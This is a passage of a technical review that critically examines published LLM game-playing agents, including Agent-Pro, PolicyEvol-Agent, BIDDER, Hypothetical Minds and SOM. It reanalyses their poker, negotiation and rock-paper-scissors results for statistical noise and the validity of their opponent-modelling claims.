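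One weak player can make everyone else at a table look skilful. In an extreme example from *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), six language-model agents played alongside a bot that bet all its chips whenever it could and another that folded whenever it could. All six agents made a profit, and the first bot's losses accounted for about 99.3% of their combined winnings. The agents folded more than 80% of their hands, so they could profit largely by waiting for good cards.

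### Why Blackjack doesn't test opponent modelling

Zhang and colleagues also tested Agent-Pro in Blackjack, where a player draws cards to get as close to 21 as possible without going over. With GPT-4, it won 40.4% of 900 games, compared with 40.9% for ReAct, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. Even a large difference would not have been evidence about opponent modelling, because the dealer must draw until reaching at least 17 and the prompt states this rule. The agent doesn't know the dealer's hidden card, but it has no strategy to infer and no one to deceive.

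Blackjack is still a useful comparison because any improvement there must come from something other than reading an opponent. Learning from 50 lost games, without replays or a search, raised Llama2-70B's win rate from 8.0% to 23.1% and Qwen-72B's from 34.1% to 36.2%. Written advice can therefore improve play when there is no opponent to model, and some of the improvement in hold'em may have come about the same way.

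### Whether the notes about opponents helped

The agent faced DQN, DMC and GPT-3.5 in both training and testing, so its notes already described the players it met in the test. The test therefore shows that the agent can apply what it learned to new cards, but not that it can learn about an unfamiliar opponent during a match.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the GPT-4 agent to see how much each contributed:

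| Version | Average chips |
|---|---|
| Plain model | 1.4 |
| Plain model with three winning hands as examples | 0.9 |
| Plain model with three losing hands as examples | 2.0 |
| Learning without beliefs | 2.5 |
| Beliefs without learning | 2.7 |
| Beliefs and learning | 4.3 |

Beliefs alone added 1.3 chips, learning alone added 1.1, and the two together added 2.9, slightly more than their sum. Zhang and colleagues found that when the agent had no written beliefs to review, its advice became vague and wordy, which may explain the extra gain.

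None of these versions removes the descriptions of opponents while keeping the general poker advice. The code that Zhang, Tang and colleagues released has separate settings for beliefs and post-game summaries, but those settings don't separate general advice from opponent descriptions either. Deleting the descriptions would be a simple test. Swapping the descriptions of DQN and DMC would be a better one, because the prompt's length and general advice would stay the same. If the agent still won 4.3 chips a game, its notes about opponents could not have mattered much.

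The agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it reads individual opponents. In 20 difficult hands, the trained agent folded less before the first public cards than the plain model did. It also raised more often than it had early in training. Its results improved most with medium-strength hands, by more than 80%. All of these changes could come from a better general strategy against a table with weak players. An agent that read individual opponents would play differently against each one, such as by bluffing more often when only a cautious player was left in the hand.

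Later work gives reason to doubt that such notes are accurate. *Readable Minds* (2026) compared 56 descriptions from poker agents' notes about one another with how the opponents had played. Only 55.4% were right about the direction in which an opponent differed from normal play, which was not significantly better than guessing. Yet agents that kept notes changed their play about twice as much over time as agents that didn't. The notes did contain some information, since the stronger descriptions tended to be about opponents whose play was more unusual.

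Agents can also draw conclusions too quickly. *From Player to Master* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to improve an agent's notes, includes notes written after just two hands of limit hold'em. The agent concluded that its opponent raised too much and advised itself not to fold to his raises, but two hands are too few to tell whether a player is aggressive or has good cards.

*Poker Arena* (2026) treats memory as something to switch on and off between sessions, which is the kind of comparison that Agent-Pro's notes needed.

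### PolicyEvol-Agent: learning during the match

Yu and Feng (2025), in *PolicyEvol-Agent*, adapted the idea for a single match against one opponent. Their agent plays 100 games of two-player Leduc Hold'em and revises its notes as it goes, without replaying any deals. Its notes are also more precise than Agent-Pro's. For each card the opponent might hold, the agent records the probability of each action before the public card appears. It keeps a similar table for its own play. After each game, it sees the opponent's card and does the following:

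1. Compare the recorded probabilities with how often the opponent has taken each action with each card.
2. Where they disagree, reflect on the opponent's motives and on what the agent did well or badly.
3. Revise the opponent's table, and describe the opponent as aggressive, conservative, neutral or flexible.
4. Use the new table to revise the agent's own strategy, taking into account what the opponent might expect.

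If the agent's notes list a 20% chance that the opponent raises with a jack, but the opponent has raised with four of eight jacks, the agent should increase its estimate. The model revises its estimates in words, so the new number may not follow from the evidence.

During a game, the agent uses the table to estimate the opponent's card. Suppose the agent holds a queen, so the opponent has a jack with probability 40%, a queen with 20% and a king with 40%. If the opponent raises 20% of jacks, 40% of queens and 90% of kings, then a raise makes a king 69% likely:

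P(king | raise) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.69

Yu and Feng's formula mistakenly divides the joint probability of the card and the action by the probability of the action given the card. In this example, that gives 0.36/0.9, or 40%, which is the probability of a king before the raise. The mistake may not have affected play, because the agent doesn't calculate the formula. Instead, the agent prompts the model to estimate the card probabilities step by step, then estimate the average chips from each legal action and choose the best action.

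Running on Alibaba's qwen-max, PolicyEvol-Agent won 123 chips from NFSP, 21 from DQN, 12 from DMC, 35 from CFR and 41 from Suspicion-Agent, which used the same model. Yu and Feng didn't test it against Agent-Pro. Each result comes from 100 games without swapped cards, so, as in the original Suspicion-Agent experiment, only the win over NFSP is clearly too large to be luck.

Yu and Feng also removed one part of the agent at a time:

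| Version | Against CFR | Against DMC | Against Suspicion-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | +35 | +12 | +41 |
| Without the action tables | +6 | −23 | −28 |
| Without beliefs about cards | −13 | −30 | −21 |
| Without plans | −21 | −56 | −44 |
| Without reflection | −7 | −16 | +19 |

The agent did worse in every case, but most of these differences could be luck. Without the action tables, it finished 133 chips lower across the three matches. If each match total has a standard deviation of 40 chips, the difference between two sets of three matches has a standard deviation of about 98. Without the plans, it finished 209 chips lower, which is stronger evidence, but a model that compares the likely payoff of each action may play better whether or not it reads its opponent well. The version without action tables lacked both the agent's own table and the opponent's, so even a clear drop wouldn't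 have shown that the opponent's table mattered.

The choice of backbone model may have mattered more than PolicyEvol-Agent's new design. Against NFSP, DQN, DMC and CFR, Suspicion-Agent averaged 27.5 chips per match with qwen-max and 62 with GPT-4, while PolicyEvol-Agent averaged 47.75.

An agent that learns during the match doesn't need copies of its opponents, as Agent-Pro does, but it also lacks Agent-Pro's checks on whether a revision helped. It has little data to learn from, too. After 30 games, the opponent has held each card about ten times, so an estimated raising rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Yu and Feng describe a cautious stage, an aggressive and unstable one around games 40 to 70, and then a stable one. However, they base this partly on winnings in blocks of ten games, which luck alone could change by about 13 chips.

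## BIDDER: inferring a hidden state and looking ahead

PolicyEvol-Agent prompts its model to guess the opponent's card and then estimate what each action is worth. BIDDER, short for "bi-directional deliberation reasoning", splits this work into separate model calls. It looks back at what the opponent has done and looks ahead by simulating the next few moves. Zhang and colleagues, who also introduced K-Level Reasoning, presented BIDDER in 2024 and tested it in two-player limit hold'em and in negotiation.

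### From past actions to a score for each move

BIDDER needs no training. At each decision, it works as follows:

1. Show the model the opponent's actions and a list of possible hidden states, and ask for the most likely state.
2. For each legal action, ask the model for the opponent's most likely reply, given that hidden state. Continue from the resulting position in the same way, up to T moves ahead.
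3. Ask the model to estimate the payoff at each point along every path, on a scale from 0 to 1, and combine the estimates into one score per action.

The model then receives the history, the hidden state and the scores, and chooses an action.

In hold'em, the hidden state is a rating of the opponent's hand from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest). As a formula, the first step is:

ŝ = argmax over s of P(s | the opponent's past actions)

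Zhang and colleagues say the language model does this inference implicitly. The model outputs a rating, and the program never calculates the probabilities.

The third step adds up the payoff estimates, r, along a path. A discount factor, β, gives later estimates less weight:

G(path) = r₀ + β r₁ + β² r₂ + … + βᵀ r_T

The score for an action is the score of the best path that begins with it:

G(a) = max of G(path) over all paths that begin with a

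Zhang and colleagues don't report the value of β or name the language model they used, so their results would be hard to reproduce.

BIDDER searches few paths because it predicts only one opponent reply at each point. With three legal actions and T = 2, there are at most 9 paths, compared with 81 if the opponent could also reply in three ways. Most searches in hold'em are smaller, because BIDDER stops when the hand ends or a new public card is due. A call usually ends the betting round, so looking two or three moves ahead matters mainly when the players keep raising. The payoff estimate has to account for everything that might happen after the next card.

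The hidden state describes the opponent's cards in the current hand, not their play style. The prompts supply the history of the current game, so a raise from a player who raises with almost any hand looks the same as a raise from one who waits for a strong hand. To exploit an opponent's habits, an agent has to know how they differ from other people's, but BIDDER relies mostly on the language model's general idea of how people bet.

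The model may also produce the scores without using the agent's own cards. The prompt for payoff estimates lists the public cards, the betting and each player's strength, which the model estimates from public information. The agent's actual cards appear in the final prompt, after the model has produced the scores.

### A single guess compared with a full posterior

The Bayesian best response in poker averages over every possible opponent. BIDDER, like the MAP response, keeps only the most likely possibility, and ignoring the others can reverse a decision.

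Suppose a bluff costs 2 chips and wins a pot of 4 if the opponent folds. With probability 0.6 the opponent is strong and will call, and with probability 0.4 the opponent is weak and will fold. An agent that settles on "strong" expects to lose 2 chips, so it rejects the bluff. Averaged over both possibilities, the bluff makes a profit:

0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = +0.4 chips

This bluff breaks even when the opponent is weak a third of the time. An agent that acts on a single guess won't try it until the opponent is more likely to be weak than not, so it misses the profitable bluffs between one third and one half. When the bet is larger than the pot, the agent bluffs too often instead. A bluff that risks 4 chips to win 2 needs the opponent to be weak two thirds of the time, but the agent would still start bluffing at one half. In limit poker the pot is usually larger than the bet, so bluffing too rarely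 would be the more common mistake.

BIDDER's second step discards information in the same way, by considering only the opponent's most likely reply. Suppose the agent knows the opponent's rating exactly, and players with that rating call a bluff 55% of the time and fold 45%. The search assumes a call and values the bluff at −2 chips, but the bluff earns 0.45 × 4 − 0.55 × 2 = +0.7 chips on average.

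The model could still correct these errors in its final decision, since it has the full history as well as the scores. Asking it for probabilities instead of a single state would help only if the probabilities were accurate. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, asked three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters to state probabilities for the opponent's hidden state in five small games. On average, the models misplaced 25% to 29% of the probability relative to the correct posterior for an equilibrium opponent. In the bluff example, an error of 7 percentage points is enough to change the decision. Larger models may be more accurate.

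### Scoring an action by its best path

Taking the best path instead of the average one is reasonable up to a point, because the agent controls its own later moves and can plan good ones. BIDDER also stops looking ahead before the next card, so it can't favour a path just because of a lucky card.

But the path with the highest estimated payoff is often the one the model has overestimated most. Suppose an action leads to two paths that are both worth 0.5, and the model estimates each at 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two averages 0.55. With nine paths, the highest estimate averages almost 0.6.

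*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this the optimizer's curse and states that the expected value of the highest estimate is at least the highest expected value. The problem is well known in Q-learning, the algorithm that inspired BIDDER's scoring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that errors of any kind can inflate the highest estimate, even when the estimates are correct on average.

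This inflation varies by action. Folding ends the hand and leaves only one path, while raising can lead to several, so the best-path rule favours staying in the hand.

Adding up the estimates has a similar effect. In ordinary Q-learning, the reward at each step is what the player receives then, which in poker is usually nothing until the hand ends. BIDDER instead has the model estimate the potential payoff at every step, so the sum counts the same potential payoff repeatedly. If the model estimates 0.5 at every point and β is 0.9, a path with two estimates scores 0.95 and a path with three scores 1.36, although the second is no better. The estimates can't be negative, so an extra step never lowers the score. Using only the last estimate on each path would avoid this.

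### Results in limit hold'em

Zhang and colleagues generated 100 deals and played each one twice, swapping the players' hands the second time. They compared BIDDER with three simpler prompts. With "direct", the model gives only an action. With chain-of-thought, it reasons first, and with Reflexion, it reasons and then checks its answer. Each column of the table shows one player's average winnings, in chips per hand, against the opponent in each row.

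| Opponent | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Reflexion | BIDDER, T = 1 | BIDDER, T = 2 | BIDDER, T = 3 | DQN | DeepCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.42 | 2.66 | 2.47 | 1.61 | 2.61 | 1.55 |
| Rule-based | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| CFR | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 2.83 | 3.39 | 2.76 | 2.86 | 2.85 |
| DQN | −0.30 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.87 | 0.06 | 3.15 |
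| DMC | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.44 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| DeepCFR | −0.30 | −0.64 | −0.53 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.39 | −5.28 | −0.67 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 1.53 | 1.59 | 1.21 | 0.07 | 1.16 |

BIDDER had the highest average at every depth, but Zhang and colleagues give no error bars. Their results still allow a rough estimate of the error, because the researchers played each pair of conventional programs from both sides. Without luck, one side's winnings would equal the other's losses, but DQN lost 5.28 chips a hand to DeepCFR, while DeepCFR won only 3.15 from DQN. Across all 15 such pairs, the mismatches imply an error of about 0.5 chips in a typical result.

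The game's known variability gives a similar figure. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, by Bowling, Burch and colleagues, puts the standard deviation of a single hand at around 5 big blinds, which gives a standard error of 0.5 big blinds over 100 independent hands.

The error would then be about 0.2 chips for an average over six opponents and about 0.3 for the difference between two such averages. BIDDER's lead over the simpler prompts at T = 1 and T = 2 is too large to be luck, but its lead over DeepCFR and the differences between its own three depths could be. Looking two moves ahead instead of one didn't change the results against three of the six opponents, probably because so many searches stopped at a new card.

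### Where the gain came from

The random player is the best test of whether BIDDER won by inferring its opponents' hands, because it ignores its cards and so nobody can infer them from its actions. BIDDER with T = 2 still won 2.47 chips a hand from the random player, 1.48 more than chain-of-thought did. BIDDER's lead over chain-of-thought was larger against the weak CFR player, at 2.56 chips a hand. These two account for 60% of its total lead across the six opponents.

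More frequent raising could explain much of this. The direct prompt produced a passive player that mostly checked and called, while BIDDER raised far more often. Raising works against a random player even without any insight, because that player will sometimes fold a good hand.

DQN's results support this explanation. DQN won 2.61 chips from the random player and 2.86 from CFR, almost exactly what BIDDER won with T = 1. In *RLCard*, the card-game toolkit that Zhang and colleagues cite for hold'em, Zha, Lai and colleagues (2019) found that DQN learned to play very aggressively in betting games. In Leduc, it raised or called at almost every decision. They noted that this naive strategy beats random players, who fold easily, but leaves DQN highly exploitable.

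Aggression alone can't explain all of BIDDER's results, because DQN lost heavily to DeepCFR while BIDDER with T = 1 won 1.45 chips a hand against DeepCFR. This doesn't show that BIDDER inferred DeepCFR's hands correctly, because it may only have been better than DQN at choosing which hands to raise.

The extra strong hands that Zhang and colleagues dealt probably also helped BIDDER. Swapping the hands kept the deals fair to both sides, but they still favored a less passive style of play. A passive player gives up the most by failing to raise strong hands, so these deals would have widened the gap between BIDDER and the passive direct prompt.

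The CFR player lost an average of 1.49 chips a hand, which is about as bad as folding every hand, or worse. The altered deals are unlikely to explain this loss, and incomplete training is a more likely cause.

Running CFR to convergence in this game takes an enormous amount of computing. Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant and still needed 900 core-years, or one processor core running for 900 years. Zha and colleagues therefore ran CFR only in Leduc.

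### Agreement with DeepCFR

Zhang and colleagues also measured "Rational Degree", the share of decisions in which a player chose the same action as DeepCFR. BIDDER scored 57% to 59%, chain-of-thought 9% and the direct prompt 5%. They conclude that BIDDER made the model's decisions more rational.

Rational Degree measures how closely a player follows one approximate equilibrium strategy, not how well the player exploits an opponent. If an opponent folds too often, the best response is to bluff with hands that an equilibrium player would give up. An agent that did this successfully would earn more and have a lower Rational Degree.

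Agreement with DeepCFR didn't predict winnings well either:

| Player | Agreement with DeepCFR | Average chips |
|---|---|---|
| BIDDER, T = 2 | 59% | 1.59 |
| DQN | 56% | 0.07 |
| CFR | 43% | −1.49 |
| DMC | 39% | 0.55 |
| Random | 34% | −0.87 |
| Chain-of-thought | 9% | 0.47 |
| Direct | 5% | 0.26 |

BIDDER chose the same action as DeepCFR least often when DeepCFR was its opponent. With T = 1, it did so in only 29% of decisions, compared with 33% for the random player, yet it won 1.45 chips a hand.

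The player given the direct prompt mostly checked and called, and it scored 5% on Rational Degree, so DeepCFR must rarely have chosen those actions in the same situations. This suggests that an agent could increase its score considerably just by raising more often, without thinking about its opponent.

Zhang and colleagues didn't run any version of BIDDER without the inferred state, so we can't tell from their results whether its winnings came from reading the opponent or from playing more aggressively. They also didn't test two obvious controls, a player that raises at every opportunity and BIDDER with a random rating in place of the inferred one. If BIDDER won as much with random ratings, the inference step could not have contributed much.

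### Recomputing the negotiation scores

In the negotiation game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each player has private values for the items. A player can accept the other's latest proposal. If time runs out without a deal, both get nothing.

In negotiation, BIDDER first has the model estimate how much the opponent values each item, from 1 to 10. The model then suggests the two most rewarding offers and estimates the payoff of each and the probability that the opponent will accept. This probability avoids the problem with single guesses, provided that the agent uses it. A demand for 9 points with a 30% chance of acceptance yields 2.7 points on average, while a demand for 6 points with an 80% chance yields 4.8.

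Zhang and colleagues report that BIDDER had the highest average score, at 22.6 points. Its five results average 22.1, not 22.6, but that is still the highest. The scores count only games that ended in a deal. Failed negotiations score zero, so multiplying each score by the agreement rate gives a player's average over all games. The table includes two search methods that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison. Monte Carlo tree search samples possible continuations at random, and Tree of Thoughts has a language model propose and evaluate them.

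| Method | Points per deal | Games with a deal | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 17.3 | 100% | 17.3 |
| Chain-of-thought | 21.8 | 73% | 16.1 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 18.7 | 74% | 14.0 |
| BIDDER | 22.1 | 60% | 13.9 |
| Direct | 15.1 | 53% | 7.8 |

BIDDER drops from first place to fourth. It also scored 44% of its points against Monte Carlo tree search, an opponent that reached a deal in every game. BIDDER averaged 30.3 points in those games. Against the other four opponents, which all used language models, it averaged 9.8 points a game, compared with 13.8 for chain-of-thought and 12.3 for Tree of Thoughts.

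BIDDER seems to have demanded more and accepted the risk of getting nothing. Against the direct prompt, it reached a deal in only 17% of games, while chain-of-thought reached one in 50%.

The quality of the deals is also evidence against accurate opponent modelling. A deal is *Pareto optimal* if no other division would make one player better off without making the other worse off. A player who knows what the opponent values should find such deals easily by giving up items that matter more to the opponent and keeping the rest. But only 13% of BIDDER's deals were Pareto optimal, compared with 29% to 32% for the other methods. BIDDER either misjudged the opponents' values or didn't use them to find good trades.

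These figures may come from very few games. Zhang and colleagues describe a 100-game experiment, but BIDDER's agreement rates are all close to multiples of one sixth (17%, 50%, 67% and 100%), and four of its five average scores are whole numbers. Six games per pairing would produce this pattern. If so, BIDDER's score against the direct prompt comes from a single deal, and the order of the middle three methods in the table means little.

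### Later tests of the same ideas

Two large comparisons from 2026 left BIDDER out, so later evidence about it is indirect. In Chen and colleagues' Leduc games, ReTA, which like BIDDER plans several moves ahead, earned about half as much as the plain model. It also did worse than the plain model in Goofspiel, a bidding game, but slightly better in Liar's Dice.

Look-ahead may go wrong partly because models change their assumptions along the way. Chen and colleagues found that over 47% of the steps in free-form planning in Leduc were unsupported because the model had reversed an earlier assumption, for instance about the opponent's hand. BIDDER guards against this by using one inferred hidden state for the whole search, but if the rating is wrong, the error affects every path.

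Models also make basic mistakes in judging hands, which would affect both the rating and the payoff estimates. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand in which GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be weak and preferred to fold, although the hand would win about 60% of the pot on average.

BIDDER's first step uses only the model's stated guess, which can be less accurate than a prediction made from the model's internal activity. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card in a small poker game, from the internal activity of three open models. In four of five tasks, the classifiers were more accurate than the models' own answers to the same question.

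BIDDER includes its guess in the final prompt, which should make the model more likely to act on it. In Kingston and colleagues' experiment, where the models chose an action and stated their belief in separate calls, the actions were best responses to the stated beliefs only 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% expected by chance. Sobotka and colleagues found that beliefs written into the prompt influenced a model's actions more strongly than its internal beliefs, but that this didn't consistently lead to higher payoffs.

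Dai and colleagues' results also cast doubt on BIDDER's win over DeepCFR. All eight language models they tested with ordinary prompts lost to DeepCFR in limit hold'em. In 100 games with swapped seats, o4-mini lost 117 chips and GPT-4o lost 167. The directly prompted model in BIDDER's experiment lost only 0.30 chips a hand to DeepCFR, or 30 per 100 hands. The DeepCFR player that BIDDER beat may have been weaker, or less suited to the altered deals.

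Dai and colleagues built ToolPoker to avoid relying on a model's own estimates. It trains a small language model to call a poker solver for the equilibrium action and the strength of its hand. Over 100 games, ToolPoker lost 5 chips to DeepCFR, while the same model without the solver lost 101. It won about 60 chips from each of three weaker programs. The solver's play is sound against any opponent, but ToolPoker doesn't adjust that play to the opponent it is facing.

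## Hypothetical Minds and SOM: explicit explanations of the opponent's choices

BIDDER guesses the strength of an opponent's hand but never checks whether the guess was right. Hypothetical Minds and SOM (Structured Opponent Modeling) instead write explanations of how the opponent chooses its moves. Hypothetical Minds keeps the explanations that correctly predict the opponent's next move, while SOM mostly keeps the ones that the language model proposes most often.

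### Scoring hypotheses by their predictions

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent for games in which the other players' strategies are hidden. After each encounter with an opponent, the agent follows these steps:

1. Work out what the opponent just played.
2. Compare this with what each of the five best hypotheses predicted, and update their values.
3. If no hypothesis has a high enough value, ask the model for a new one. The prompt includes the history and the best earlier hypotheses, so the model can refine them.
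4. Ask the model, separately for each hypothesis, what the opponent will do next if that hypothesis is true.
5. Choose a reply to the prediction of the best hypothesis.

A hypothesis is a sentence such as "the opponent always plays scissors". Its value, V, starts at 0 and changes after every prediction:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is +1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong, and the learning rate α is 0.3. A hypothesis counts as validated when V reaches 0.7. The agent then relies on it and stops writing new ones until V falls below 0.7. If no hypothesis is validated, the agent uses the newest one.

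Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays the move that beats the agent's last move. The agent has just played scissors and has two hypotheses, "always plays rock" (A) and "counters my last move" (B).

| Round | Agent's last move | A predicts | B predicts | Opponent plays | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scissors | Rock | Rock | Rock | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Paper | Rock | Scissors | Scissors | −0.09 | 0.51 |
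| 3 | Rock | Rock | Paper | Paper | −0.36 | 0.66 |

In round 2, for example, A's value becomes 0.30 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.30) = −0.09. The first round can't separate the hypotheses because they make the same prediction. A fourth correct prediction would raise B to 0.76 and validate it. (In a 2025 paper, Cross and colleagues say that three correct predictions are typically enough, but from a starting value of 0 it takes four.)

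A hypothesis that is right a fraction p of the time has a long-run average value of 2p − 1, so the threshold corresponds to 85% accuracy. The last four predictions carry about three quarters of the weight, which lets the agent drop an outdated hypothesis quickly. One mistake lowers the value of a hypothesis with a perfect record from 1 to 0.4.

However, the agent also drops true hypotheses when the opponent is noisy. V exceeds 0.7 only if the last two predictions were both right. Against a bot that follows its rule 90% of the time, even an agent that has identified the rule exactly meets this condition in at most 81% of rounds.

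The threshold is an even bigger problem for habits that are only tendencies. If an opponent plays rock 70% of the time, the best prediction is always rock, but its value averages only 0.4. The hypothesis is true and would help the agent win, yet it would usually remain unvalidated. Bayesian updating handles such opponents better because a strategy doesn't have to predict nearly every move correctly. Many useful facts about poker players are tendencies of this kind.

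### Results in Running With Scissors

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-player environments. Its competitive game, Running With Scissors, is rock-paper-scissors on a map. Two players collect yellow, purple and blue items, which stand for rock, paper and scissors. When one fires a beam at the other, they duel, and the proportions of items they hold determine the payoff. A player with five rocks, one paper and one scissors wins 3.57 points from a player with one rock, one paper and six scissors.

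Neither player sees what the other has collected, so the agent has to infer the opponent's items from its own items and the payoff. As in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a consistently positive score is good evidence that the agent anticipated its opponent's choices.

The table gives average points per episode, with standard errors over five episodes. All four agents used GPT-4. ReAct reasons before acting, Reflexion also reviews its results, and PlanReAct writes a high-level plan first.

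| Opponent | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | PlanReAct | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 50.5 ± 4.4 | 17.9 ± 9.5 | 15.6 ± 4.3 | 14.3 ± 8.6 |
| Always paper | 59.6 ± 4.0 | 13.2 ± 6.8 | 13.0 ± 4.4 | 2.7 ± 2.3 |
| Always scissors | 63.8 ± 5.1 | 31.0 ± 6.5 | 14.4 ± 3.3 | 29.0 ± 4.3 |
| Counters the agent's last choice | 23.2 ± 4.7 | −3.5 ± 3.5 | 21.1 ± 5.0 | −2.3 ± 4.2 |
| May switch after two duels | 40.6 ± 11.1 | 30.9 ± 5.4 | 13.2 ± 6.4 | 12.8 ± 4.7 |
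| Switches after one duel | 48.5 ± 6.3 | 1.9 ± 4.2 | 9.0 ± 5.1 | −1.5 ± 6.1 |

Hypothetical Minds had the highest average in these six scenarios and in three others. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning, PPO and OPRE, scored close to zero throughout.

PlanReAct is the most informative comparison because it differs from Hypothetical Minds only in how it makes its high-level plan. Against opponents who never changed their choice, Hypothetical Minds won three to five times as much as PlanReAct. Against the opponent who countered the agent's last choice, the two won about the same amount.

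This is the opposite of what one might expect, because an opponent who always plays rock is the easiest to explain. In the simpler game that Fan and colleagues used, GPT-4 could see such opponents' moves and beat them without special help. In Running With Scissors, Hypothetical Minds uses a separate step, with worked examples, to deduce the opponent's items from the payoff. Some of its advantage may therefore come from knowing what the opponent played rather than from explaining why.

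In one of the other three scenarios, a "gullible" opponent is supposed to watch what the agent collects and counter it, so the agent should win by feinting. The agent averaged 12.9 points, but that score may not reflect successful feinting. Cross and colleagues explain that the opponent rarely scouted effectively and often just repeated its choice.

### Opponents that switch strategy

Two of the scenarios test whether the agent can cope with a change in an opponent's strategy. In the first, a third of the opponents switch after the second duel to the choice that beats the agent's natural counter. For example, an opponent who started with rock switches to scissors, which beats the agent's counter, paper. Hypothetical Minds averaged about 10 points more than Reflexion in this scenario, but the standard error of that difference is about 12.

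In the second scenario, every opponent changes after the first duel. Three quarters switch once and don't change again, and the rest keep countering the agent's last choice. Hypothetical Minds did far better than the other agents.

But these switches come too early to test whether the agent can give up an established belief. A hypothesis needs at least four correct predictions to be validated, and the opponents switch after one or two duels, so the agent only has to avoid settling on an explanation too soon. Its update rule suggests that it would also react quickly to a later switch, since two wrong predictions in a row lower the value of even a perfect hypothesis from 1 to slightly below 0. In the poker example, by contrast, the loose opponent could become tight and check seven weak hands before the Bayesian player went back to folding. An opponent who switches after 20 duels would test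 whether the agent does react quickly.

Cross and colleagues also ran an eight-player version, in which the agent keeps separate hypotheses about each opponent and can choose whom to duel. The agent scored best in six of eight scenarios. In three of the eight, two thirds of the opponents stuck to one choice and the others switched to whatever beats the counter to that choice. The agent did best in two of these, with 16.2 and 11.6 points, but lost 2.6 points on average in the third, where Reflexion won 10.6. They attribute the loss largely to one episode in which the minority exploited the agent.

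### Which parts of Hypothetical Minds helped

Cross and colleagues compared five versions of the agent in the two-player game. The agent did better when it wrote a hypothesis and planned a reply in separate model calls than when it did both in one call. Zhang and colleagues found the same with K-Level Reasoning. Scoring the hypotheses improved results further, and letting the model refine earlier hypotheses helped most against the opponent who countered the agent's last choice.

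Keeping at least one past hypothesis made the biggest difference. Keeping more than three added little, and keeping more than five may have made play worse. GPT-4 sometimes found the right explanation without any scoring, but not reliably, and without a record of past hypotheses it had to find the explanation again every round.

Another version proposed strategies for the agent instead of hypotheses about the opponent. It did well against adaptive opponents but poorly against fixed ones. Cross and colleagues conclude that explicit theory of mind is crucial for recognising fixed behaviour. But this version also scored its strategies by the points they earned or would have earned, rather than by their predictions, so either change could have caused the difference.

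Rewards during an episode also support the method, since they were near zero or negative before a hypothesis was validated and high afterwards. Part of the rise just before validation is automatic, because a hypothesis can pass the threshold only after several correct predictions. The high rewards after validation are better evidence, because the threshold does not guarantee them.

The later experiment in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which used GPT-4o and Brockbank and Vul's fixed bots, is easier to interpret because the agent sees every move. Cross and colleagues found that Hypothetical Minds won 74–77% of rounds against most of the simple bots. Without hypotheses, GPT-4o won 14–50% of rounds when it reasoned before moving, and beat chance against only one bot when it moved without reasoning.

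With GPT-4o, the agent did worse than chance against the copying bot, the exception among the simple bots. GPT-4o often wrongly inferred that this bot was countering the agent's last move. After playing rock, for example, the agent expected paper and played scissors, which lost to the bot's copied rock. Scoring can reject such a hypothesis, but the agent then acts on the newest one, which may be the same mistake in different words. With Llama 3 as the backbone, the agent exploited the copying bot easily.

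Scoring therefore helps only if the model eventually proposes a strategy close to the opponent's real one. When Cross and colleagues added the correct strategy to a larger set of hypotheses, the agent could pick it out and did nearly as well as possible against all but the most complex bot. Drawing more hypotheses or more varied ones from the model didn't solve the problem. The agent improved only when the researchers changed the kinds of strategies it considered.

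### SOM: a graph of the opponent's reasoning

*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) represents the opponent's decision as a graph. Some nodes stand for things the agent can observe, such as the last round's average in a guessing game, and the final node stands for the opponent's action. The *intermediate nodes* between them stand for what the opponent might believe or intend.

The graph starts with a direct link from every observation to the action. After each move by the opponent, SOM updates it in four steps:

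1. *Reflection*: the model sees the observations and the opponent's action, and writes an explanation of how one led to the other.
2. *Extraction*: a second call turns the explanation into a chain with at most one intermediate node, such as "low health → urgency → bid".
3. *Merging*: another call checks whether the new node means the same as an existing one. If so, the existing node's count goes up by 1. If not, SOM adds the new node with a count of 1.
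4. *Pruning*: SOM keeps the K intermediate nodes with the highest counts and deletes the others. Cao and colleagues set K to 2.

SOM predicts the opponent's next move by working through the graph, reaching each node only after the nodes that lead to it. In the guessing game, one finished graph had the intermediate nodes "opponent's estimation of the current average" and "opponent's adjustment strategy". If the last average was 30, the model might first infer that the opponent expects an average of 28 this time, then that the opponent usually chooses a number a little below its own estimate, and finally that it will choose 25.

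For each inference, the prompt includes similar examples from earlier play. SOM stores these examples separately for each opponent, and only when the final prediction was correct. All opponents share one graph, so the examples contain most of what SOM learns about an individual opponent.

The name comes from the *structural causal model*, a standard way to represent causes as a graph in which each variable is a function of the variables that point to it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SOM's links are dependencies inferred from observation, not verified causes of the opponent's choices. An experimenter could check a link by changing one observation while holding the others fixed, for instance by giving the opponent less health to see whether it bids more.

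### SOM's results and prediction accuracy

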